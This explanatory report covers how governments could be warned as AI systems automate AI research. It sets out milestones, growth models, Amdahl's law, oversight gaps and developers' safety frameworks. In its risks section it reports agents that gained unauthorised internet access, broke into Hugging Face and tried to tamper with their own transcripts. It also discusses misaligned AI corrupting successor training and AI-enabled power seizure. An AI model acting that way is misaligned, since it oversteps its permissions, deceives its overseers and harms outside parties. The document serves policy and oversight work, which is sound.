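# Early warning to governments about automated AI research: milestones, triggers and responses

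## What would a warning about automated AI research warn of?

AI research automation means how much of the work of developing AI is done by AI systems, and how difficult that work is. Two years ago it was slight. Now AI systems write most of the code at the leading developers and help run experiments. Some researchers, policy groups and AI companies want developers to tell governments when automation reaches set levels. Governments could then tighten oversight, prepare emergency measures or open talks with other states, depending on the level.

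These proposals respond to a worry about how fast AI could improve. AI systems may help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the loop ran fast enough, it would compress years of progress into months or less. This is usually called an "intelligence explosion", a term that *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces to a passage that the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for taking the possibility seriously, and its 22 authors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

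### How the loop works

A frontier AI company employs thousands of researchers, and it has enough computing hardware (compute) to run many copies of a trained model at once. So when a model can do a research task as well as a person, the company can put far more labour on the task than it could ever hire. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which can stand for a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could supply the labour of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's models.

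That labour goes into software, meaning training methods, data, code and how efficiently models run. Each improvement makes the next model more capable or cheaper, and the company can put the new model to work on research almost at once. AI also helps to design chips, but factories and data centres take years to build, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. Older technologies also helped to improve themselves, as when better chips powered better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the work it does. As it replaces people on more tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process.

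Whether the loop accelerates or peters out depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, written *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when research labour doubles. Chan and colleagues derive it from a standard growth model in which *A* is software quality and *E* is effective research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps (it falls when researchers duplicate each other's work), and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so *E* rises in step with *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and *r* is λ divided by β. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace. Progress accelerates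 for as long as *r* is above 1, which cannot be forever because software will eventually run into physical and computational limits.

The best available estimates, by Ho and Whitfill, use the history of three subfields of AI research and put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other obstacle, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the evidence is thin, and for two of the three subfields the 90% range extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Compute was also growing quickly in the years the data cover, so the estimates may attribute to software some gains that hardware made possible. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for labour. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run, which may make them too low. An *r* above 1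 is a reasonable best guess, but governments should treat it as uncertain.

### What could slow it down

Diminishing returns, which *r* captures, are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. Another is compute. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. Data could also limit progress, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have so far got round this mainly in fields such as mathematics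 and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

Tasks that are hard to automate are a third friction. If AI does nine-tenths of a job a hundred times faster, the last tenth takes up most of the time that remains. Theoretical work suggests that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome this, but there is almost no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Finally, some processes are slow. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and it is not clear that adding researchers would shorten it.

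The companies already report some of these frictions. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once its model Claude produces code faster than people can read it.

### How far automation has gone

The most quoted figure also comes from Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This measure includes any code that passed review, regardless of its importance. Lines merged per engineer per day were eight times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower.

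Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, uses a stricter measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic both defined this measure and calculated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, when about three-quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement.

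OpenAI instead measures how long its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, spend running, whether or not they produce useful results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. Over the six months to mid-August, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI nonetheless judges that it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under direction, and it aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a comparable forecast in May, telling Axios'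 *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

All of these figures describe activity inside a company, but a warning system needs to measure the pace of progress. Productivity can rise without an equal rise in progress, because a researcher who gets four times as much done still waits for the same training runs and shares the same compute. How much staff productivity must rise to double overall progress is disputed. Anthropic put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) argues in reply that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough.

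The best outside evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with some 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. If the central estimate is right, it fits Redwood's view better than Anthropic's, unless staff productivity rose about tenfold between spring and autumn.

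A doubling is still far from an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains were not yet large enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though newer systems were probably approaching that level.

### The risks, and the reasons for doubt

A warning would concern three dangers. The most obvious is that progress outruns society's ability to adapt. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself, but people must manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where attack and defence both happen on computers.

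Human oversight could also weaken. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expect automated research to leave fewer outputs that people can follow and less time to check them. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could then corrupt the training of its successor. There is some evidence that AI agents can escape containment. In a 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Nobody has caught an AI system corrupting its successor's training, so that risk remains conjecture.

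Automated AI research could also weaken checks on power. Courts, rival firms and rival states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might strike first. Within a country, a government or company that had automated its key functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep control.

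Some experts doubt the acceleration itself. At the workshop, participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting a plateau well before that. Some observers see AI coding tools as useful but unremarkable, like spreadsheets or modern programming languages. The camps also hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the disagreement, which makes a warning harder to design. Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, but says it could if more compute and data don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or if chips or electricity run short.

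Others accept the acceleration but doubt that it would cause harm. They argue that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that new technologies would still need physical experiments, supply chains and permits. AI could also speed up safety research, and if capabilities spread quickly between companies and countries, none would pull far ahead. Chan and colleagues grant all of this but still think the stakes justify preparation. Participants in a workshop held by Toner and colleagues broadly agreed that preparation is justified, though they agreed on little else.

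### Why outsiders would learn late

Developers generally use a new model themselves before they sell it, which is called internal deployment, and research is among the first uses. A government that watches public releases therefore has outdated information, and the faster progress is, the more outdated the information becomes. Toner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an enormous acceleration happens in secret and the outside world notices only when the resulting systems begin to act in it. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either cover internal research use poorly or don't specify which indicators a company must report.

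When disclosure is voluntary, a company can keep its uncertainty and evidence from the public. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which saw both versions, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Even after METR published this finding in November, the public could not check the reasoning behind its wider assessment,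 because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

### The parts of a warning system

The episode contains most of what a warning system needs, in improvised form. The system starts with a milestone, a stated and checkable level of automation or of its effects, such as a doubling in the pace of progress. A developer that reaches or nears the milestone sends the government a notice. The next step is certification, in which someone with the authority to do so must decide whether the developer has reached the milestone. In the Anthropic case, METR could express a view, but not a binding one. The last step is the response, which is whatever the government does as a result.

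A milestone becomes a trigger only when someone has attached a response to it in advance. An escalation ladder is an ordered series of triggers, each with its own government actions. The arrangement provides lead time, which is the interval between the warning and either the harm or the point when the useful options are gone. Each step takes up some of that time. A milestone set too high leaves little lead time to begin with, and a slow certifier can use up the rest.

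### Where the idea came from

AI companies set the first such triggers for themselves. Several adopted if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action, such as stronger security, if a model reaches a stated capability. In March 2025 METR, which had helped many developers write such policies, took the approach to the US government. METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that developers could not coordinate on common standards by themselves. It suggested that developers notify the government when training runs pass set levels of compute or capability, and that the government prepare stronger interventions before it needed them. METR also recommended measuring research automation inside the leading companies, for example through the ratio of their research spending on compute to their spending on labour, and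 expected this to give early warning of upheaval. But it did not connect the two proposals, so the notices would cover training runs and not research automation. At the time the best systems could handle tasks that take a person about half an hour.

In January 2026 Toner and colleagues called for better access to indicators of automation, which then depended almost wholly on patchy voluntary releases. In July staff at the major AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research. In September OpenAI wrote that the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.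 Anthropic announced plans that month to embed outside evaluators in the company. Chan and colleagues, also in September, asked policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports to governments and auditors, and to prepare measures that later evidence would trigger.

Not everyone who supports the reporting supports the measures that might follow from it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (Institute for Progress, 2026) objects that "pacing" is a vague word that could cover many policies, and that slowing AI would delay new medicines and economic growth. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

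## Which milestones could serve as triggers?

There is no agreement yet on which milestones should trigger a government response. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, set up the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* to develop thresholds with AI companies and government safety bodies. According to the initiative, there is broad agreement that self-improving AI is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

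A good milestone has to come early enough to leave a government useful options after it is confirmed. Someone outside the company must be able to measure it, or at least check the company's own measurement. It should also be hard to game, because companies have reason to report low numbers if they expect restrictions, or high ones if they are courting investors. Salvaggio (2026), in the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic's figures on automation were circulating as the company prepared to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The milestone must also track the danger itself, whether that is runaway progress, weaker human control or concentrated power.

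Meeting all of these tests at once is hard. A milestone low enough to give plenty of warning may be reached when nothing dangerous is happening, and one precise enough to measure is usually a proxy for what people worry about. The candidates fall into five families, and none does well on every test.

| Family | Early? | Measurable? | Hard to game? | Tracks the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and task-length scores | Yes | Yes, with access to the model | No | Weakly |
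| Share of work automated | Yes | With company data | Depends on the definition | Weakly, until the share is very high |
| Measured speedup of progress | Only if acceleration is gradual | Roughly, with company data | Partly | Well for pace, poorly for control |
| Strength of the feedback loop | Yes, in theory | Not yet | Unknown | Well for self-sustaining acceleration |
| Loss of meaningful human review | Possibly | Partly | No, if review becomes a formality | Well for control |

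### What researchers would watch for

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the fullest record of what AI researchers would count as a milestone. It is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

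The sample was not random. The team invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and referrals. A single author developed the categories for sorting the answers, and an AI model helped classify people's positions. The counts therefore show which ideas were in circulation but are a poor guide to how common each one is among AI researchers.

Milestones came up in 22 of the interviews. Coding was the most common, with eight mentions. A professor in China suggested watching for a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI models. Several people pointed to the length of task that AI can complete alone, which METR measures by how long the same task takes a person. One company researcher was waiting for AI to complete 40-hour tasks, which he thought might take five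 more doublings in task length. He assumed one doubling every four months, which would put the milestone in about spring 2027.

Participants in five interviews mentioned what the study calls existence proofs, which are single demonstrations that AI can do something, even if not yet reliably. One nonprofit researcher gave the example of an AI system that trains a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) with very little human help. A doctoral student wanted to see AI invent a new method for the later stages of training and show that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters. Other participants would look for a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity, or for the point at which people can no longer understand how a model works. Two thought the sign would be companies starting to keep their best models for internal research.

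AI developers have already reached or come close to some of these milestones. The automated "research intern" that OpenAI judged it had achieved by August 2026 is close to the 40-hour mark, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Neither has so far amounted to an intelligence explosion.

### Test scores and task length

Test scores have practical advantages. An evaluator with access to a model can run the test independently of the developer and repeat it for each new model. If scores follow a steady trend, future scores can be forecast, so a government could prepare for a 40-hour milestone a year or more ahead.

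But a high benchmark score may be weak evidence that AI can do research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely neglect other parts of the work, such as coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed also distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. AI could therefore reach the top score on a coding test while humans still do the part of research that limits progress.

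The length of task an AI can handle also depends on the success rate required. The four-month doubling rate was for tasks that models complete half the time. At an 80% success rate, the best model available when Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote could handle tasks that take an expert 70 minutes. If a trigger specified only "40-hour tasks", the company and the government could choose different success rates and disagree by many months about when the trigger had been reached.

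Limited access to models is another problem. Of the 25 interviewees, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they do, outsiders who test only released models would find out late that a milestone had been reached.

### The share of work that AI does

The share of work automated seems to be a more direct measure, and companies already publish versions of it. Anthropic, for example, gives a figure of more than 80% of merged code. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an employee's account that OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct, but it gives no percentage for the company.

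A high share does not necessarily mean a large speedup. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of research work tenfold and leaves the other 20% as slow as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days for the unchanged part and 8 for the rest, so 28 in all. The whole goes 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if the automated part took no time at all, the 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*:

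overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It gives the following results:

| Share of work sped up | AI part 10 times faster | AI part 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The share in this formula is a share of the time that the whole project used to take. Triggers based on code go wrong because they measure a share of the code instead, and writing code is only part of research. If coding took up 30% of the time (a figure chosen only for illustration) and AI now wrote 80% of the code ten times faster, AI would have sped up 24% of the work, and the whole project would go about 1.3 times faster. A government that had set its trigger at 80% of code would have received a notice about a modest gain in productivity.

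AI's share of the work is too blunt a measure when that share is high. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, raising its share from 95% to 99% triples the overall speedup, from about 17 times to about 50. An auditor would struggle to tell those two shares apart, particularly as the work changes. People may spend less time writing experiments and more time checking them, and a company may drop steps it once thought necessary. The formula leaves out such changes and assumes that the slow tasks have to wait for the fast ones.

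So a share-based trigger should be based on time and focus mainly on the work people still do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their hours, how many researchers they employ, how they allocate computing power, and how much of their research budget goes to capital rather than labour. They consider headcount, compute and the capital share fairly easy to collect. Researchers' time is harder to record, but it is probably the closest match to the share in the formula.

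### Measured speedup

A government could measure progress directly instead of estimating it from tasks. Davidson's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025) makes the most specific proposal of this kind. He addresses it to developers and calls it rough, but a government could use the same levels.

Davidson's danger threshold is AI that could make a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would halve every four instead. Better training methods alone would then produce an eightfold gain in a year, which he compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without extra compute. He thinks a threefold speedup would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks. Amdahl's law gives a similar figure: if AI does its tasks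 ten times faster, it must cover about 74% of the work to triple the overall pace.

Because a threefold speedup would already be dangerous, Davidson wants developers to act on either of two earlier warning signs:

- **Progress has doubled.** The developer has made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. The long period guards against a lucky run. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough.
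- **AI can do many research tasks alone.** The developer gives each new model a test, perhaps of ten research tasks. The test need not predict the speedup. It only has to be easy enough that a model which fails it almost certainly could not triple the pace of progress.

The test is needed because the measured doubling would come too late if progress jumped suddenly. It also avoids much of the weakness of benchmarks, since a model's failure can be reassuring even if a pass proves little. If a model passes but the developer doubts that the result matters, Davidson suggests a pause while a small group of staff try the model in a controlled experiment. If the developer then goes ahead, it should review that decision every month for six months.

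If either sign appears, the developer should pause unless it already has strong protections. The main ones are security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model, safeguards that prevent a misaligned AI from corrupting the development process, and a responsible outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions. Davidson also suggests speed limits on development. With less confidence, Davidson suggests that when running AI internally, the developer use more than twice as much compute for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as for improving capabilities.

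Davidson recommends measuring software progress every two months, but the standard version of his doubling sign uses an 18-month window. Based on the estimates of *r* (the returns to research effort) given earlier, the pace of progress after full automation could rise tenfold in about that time. The six-month version is safer if progress accelerates that quickly, though it requires stronger evidence about the cause.

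That evidence is hard to get even from inside a company. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but Bot Mutiny reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. The true pace could therefore be well short of Davidson's warning sign or already at his danger threshold. The comparison is only approximate, because METR measured general capability against a 2024–25 baseline, while Davidson's proposal concerns software progress since 2020–23. A recent baseline can also hide acceleration that had already happened.

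It is also unclear why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 once it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Other companies may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Lorica adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways.

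With uncertainty this wide, an exact numerical threshold invites pointless argument. Anthropic publicly said "not yet" in August, but Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculation, one of the company's own leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold much like Davidson's doubling, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's evidence as showing that the company has crossed it. A government would do better to set a range and respond when the evidence makes a doubling plausible. Davidson already applies that standard to the question of cause.

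### The strength of the feedback loop

Speed alone doesn't reveal whether progress is feeding on itself. A company might double its pace by hiring people and buying chips, and then simply stay at the new pace. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September, tries to define the point at which improvement becomes self-amplifying. It depends on a ratio:

R_AI = χa/σ

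The term *a* is how much a slight improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that gain is lost because people must review the AI's work, test it and build it into the next model, and χ (chi) is the fraction that survives. The term σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder as the easiest improvements run out. When R_AI is above 1, each small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the gains fade.

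Suppose, for illustration, that a small improvement could raise later productivity by 3%, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 2% harder. R_AI is then 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the company streamlines its reviews so that 80% of the gain survives, the ratio rises to 2.4/2, or 1.2, and the loop becomes self-amplifying even though the model is no more capable than before. This is why Burtsev argues that no particular level of AI capability marks the boundary.

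R_AI resembles *r* and has the same threshold of 1, but it applies to a company as it is now, with people still involved in the research, whereas *r* describes what happens once AI does all of it.

In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or staff speeds up progress without changing R_AI, so rapid progress doesn't by itself show that there is a self-amplifying loop. A loop can also exist without rapid progress, because one just above the boundary starts slowly and looks like ordinary acceleration. The time an improvement takes to return in a successor model also limits the loop's speed. With R_AI at 1.2 and a half-year cycle, a small gain would take almost two years to double, however much research the company did. With a cycle of about five weeks, it could double in under five months. A government that can't measure R_AI could still learn something by tracking the length of the cycle.

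Burtsev's simulations also suggest that crossing the boundary is not the same as being in danger. In his baseline scenario, which has no feedback, AI reaches broad human-level competence in 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. Feedback too weak to cross the boundary still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In another run, R_AI rises slightly above 1 and falls back before human-level AI arrives, but human-level AI still arrives in 13 years instead of 24. With very strong feedback, superintelligence follows human-level AI in less than half a year. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism and does not offer them as forecasts.

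If each company reports only on itself, governments could miss self-amplification across the industry. Companies learn from one another through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. In the model, this exchange can make the industry as a whole self-amplifying even when each individual company is below the boundary. Every company could then truthfully report that it had not reached the milestone.

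The ratio R_AI can't yet serve as a trigger, because nobody has direct estimates of its main components. Estimating them would require tracking, over several development cycles, how much improvements in AI research ability raise later productivity, how much of the gain reaches successor models, and how quickly research is getting harder. Governments could ask companies to start keeping the relevant records, but a legal threshold at R_AI = 1 would be premature.

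### The loss of meaningful human review

The four families discussed so far mostly concern the pace of progress. But some of the danger comes from people losing control of the process, which could happen even at a moderate pace. Scribner similarly considers the arrival of self-improving AI less dangerous in itself than a lack of human control combined with rogue agents.

Field and colleagues quote an early statement by an international group of scientists, made at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This limit is hard to apply because approval can become a formality. A person who clicks "accept" on thousands of unread changes has formally approved them, and a company under pressure could easily keep requiring the click after its staff have stopped reading the changes.

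Chan, Padarath and colleagues offer a more demanding standard, under which people have oversight only if they understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could shrink the gap, because researchers would have more time to check results, AI systems leave detailed records, and companies can monitor them more closely than they could monitor human staff. It could also widen the gap, because people would have more to check and because researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to catch mistakes.

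Companies could look for a widening gap by checking past work for AI errors that their reviewers missed. This would be the most direct evidence, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues also rank it among the most laborious to collect. Easier starting points include lists of what AI systems have permission to do and records of how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Nobody has established how much oversight is enough, and companies and governments may disagree, so these measures work better for detecting change than for defining a safe level. One milestone might be a sharp rise in the share of important changes that no person has examined.

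Changes in human review may also give early notice of acceleration. Anthropic already expects review to become its bottleneck, and one professor in the interview study predicted that companies would try to remove people from the process once they slowed it down. In Burtsev's terms, removing a slow reviewer lets more of the AI's gains reach the next model, which strengthens the loop. Removing the reviewer could therefore weaken oversight and bring self-amplification closer, and the change would show up in the company's permissions and procedures before it affected benchmark scores.

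### Telling routine development from recursive self-improvement

AI companies have long used software to improve their software, so a trigger needs to exclude this ordinary work. The Institute for Security and Technology sets two conditions for recursive self-improvement. An AI system's changes to its own design, training or code must make it meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements.

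The definition helps, but it depends heavily on how one reads "meaningfully". The institute expects the change to come gradually, through improvements to models, their tools and the systems that coordinate many agents, with no single breakthrough. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the opening piece of the institute's series on the subject, therefore asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards, as well as how to recognise recursive self-improvement itself.

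A Chinese proposal gives one possible answer. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a July essay on a business news site whose title means "When AI starts to build itself", criticises the approaches of OpenAI and Anthropic for starting from a model's capabilities and the catastrophes it might cause. The essay instead divides the loop into five levels, according to what the AI does:

1. AI gives ordinary help with research. No extra limits apply.
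2. AI optimises towards a goal that people have fixed. Developers must isolate the system and keep logs.
3. AI forms its own hypotheses and changes the structure of systems. Developers must restrict its resources and permissions and accept outside testing.
4. AI carries out most of the research process. Developers need a special licence and face continuous audits.
5. AI runs the full loop. Unsupervised development is prohibited in principle, and every experiment requires the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

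AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system discussed in the essay, probably belongs at level 2. It uses the company's Gemini models to propose algorithms and keeps those that do best in automatic evaluations. Google has applied it to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. According to the essay, all publicly known cases of self-improvement are still partial.

The levels describe things an inspector could look for, such as who sets the goal and what the system may change. They also allow duties to increase step by step. But level 4 depends on AI doing "most" of the research, which raises the same difficulties as any attempt to measure AI's share of the work. Large companies would also have projects at several levels at once, so a scheme like this would probably work better for classifying individual projects than whole companies.

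### Whether any concrete line can track the risk

Field and colleagues' interviewees were split on red lines, which the study defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the concern directly but is nearly impossible to test for.

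Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought that enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance. They also worried that a line set too early could hold back useful work and that one set too late would be useless. One company researcher expected that AI might cross any near-term threshold without much happening, and that the threshold would look silly in hindsight. Code-share figures since then give that prediction some support. By contrast, a former company researcher called red lines the "dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can at least see a crude rule.

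Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it. They and others suggested mandatory reports on research automation and more visibility into companies' internal use of their models. This answers part of the objection, because a mistaken milestone does less harm if it triggers only a report than if it triggers a halt. Milestones are still needed, because someone has to decide which developments a company must report and when a report calls for action.

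Chan, Padarath and colleagues accept that none of their measures matches automation or its effects perfectly, but argue that combining measures can offset the weaknesses of each. For example, if companies were using AI for more high-stakes decisions and also finding more defects in AI-generated research, the two facts together would be more worrying than either alone. A rising share of AI-written code would mean little if the pace of progress did not change. If the pace also doubled, and people were examining fewer of the important changes, the rise would be much harder to explain innocently.

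How a government combines indicators should depend on the response they trigger. Any one of Davidson's warning signs is enough to raise the alarm, so the second can detect a sudden jump that the first would miss. This approach catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms, so it suits responses that impose little burden, such as a request for more data. For more burdensome measures, a government could require several indicators to be met.

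Combining indicators helps most when their errors are independent, but often they wouldn't be, because surveys, time records, compute figures and error logs all come from the same company. Using more indicators reduces the effect of noise, but offers much less protection against a company that skews all its numbers in the same direction. At least one indicator should come from outside the company, such as a test that an independent evaluator runs on its newest internal model. Someone will also have to judge which indicators to believe when they disagree, as METR's did.

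## What have AI developers promised to tell governments?

Most evidence about research automation starts out as a company's private data, so a government's first warning depends on what companies have agreed to share, which is very little. Anthropic used to promise to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection, but its current policy does not include that promise. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments under certain conditions. OpenAI has committed to reporting safety incidents where the law requires it, but this would not cover a model that automates research without causing an incident.

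These pledges appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe the capabilities that worry them and what they will do when a model has them. Governments helped spread the practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitments set no deadline for sharing these details and specified no event that would require it.

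Companies have mostly published the safety frameworks they promised. METR counted twelve developers with frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, when Anthropic's 2025 policy was still in force. The promise to hold back has proved weaker, and Anthropic dropped its own unconditional version in February 2026.

### What the frameworks contain

| Developer | Threshold for research automation | What the company does | Telling a government |
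|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace all its research staff, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Stronger security, fuller monitoring, alignment tests, outside review | No pledge |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | AI substantially accelerates progress; at a higher level, it could replace any team working on AI capabilities | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | "Aim to share", if the risk is material and unmitigated |
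| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | High: AI acts as a capable engineering assistant to every researcher. Critical: AI can improve itself | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Reports incidents where the law requires; no pledge in its governance framework to report a threshold |
| Meta (2025) | None | Not applicable | No threshold to report |
| xAI (2025) | None | Not applicable | No threshold to report |

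Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. The other three developers set thresholds for research automation but define them quite differently.

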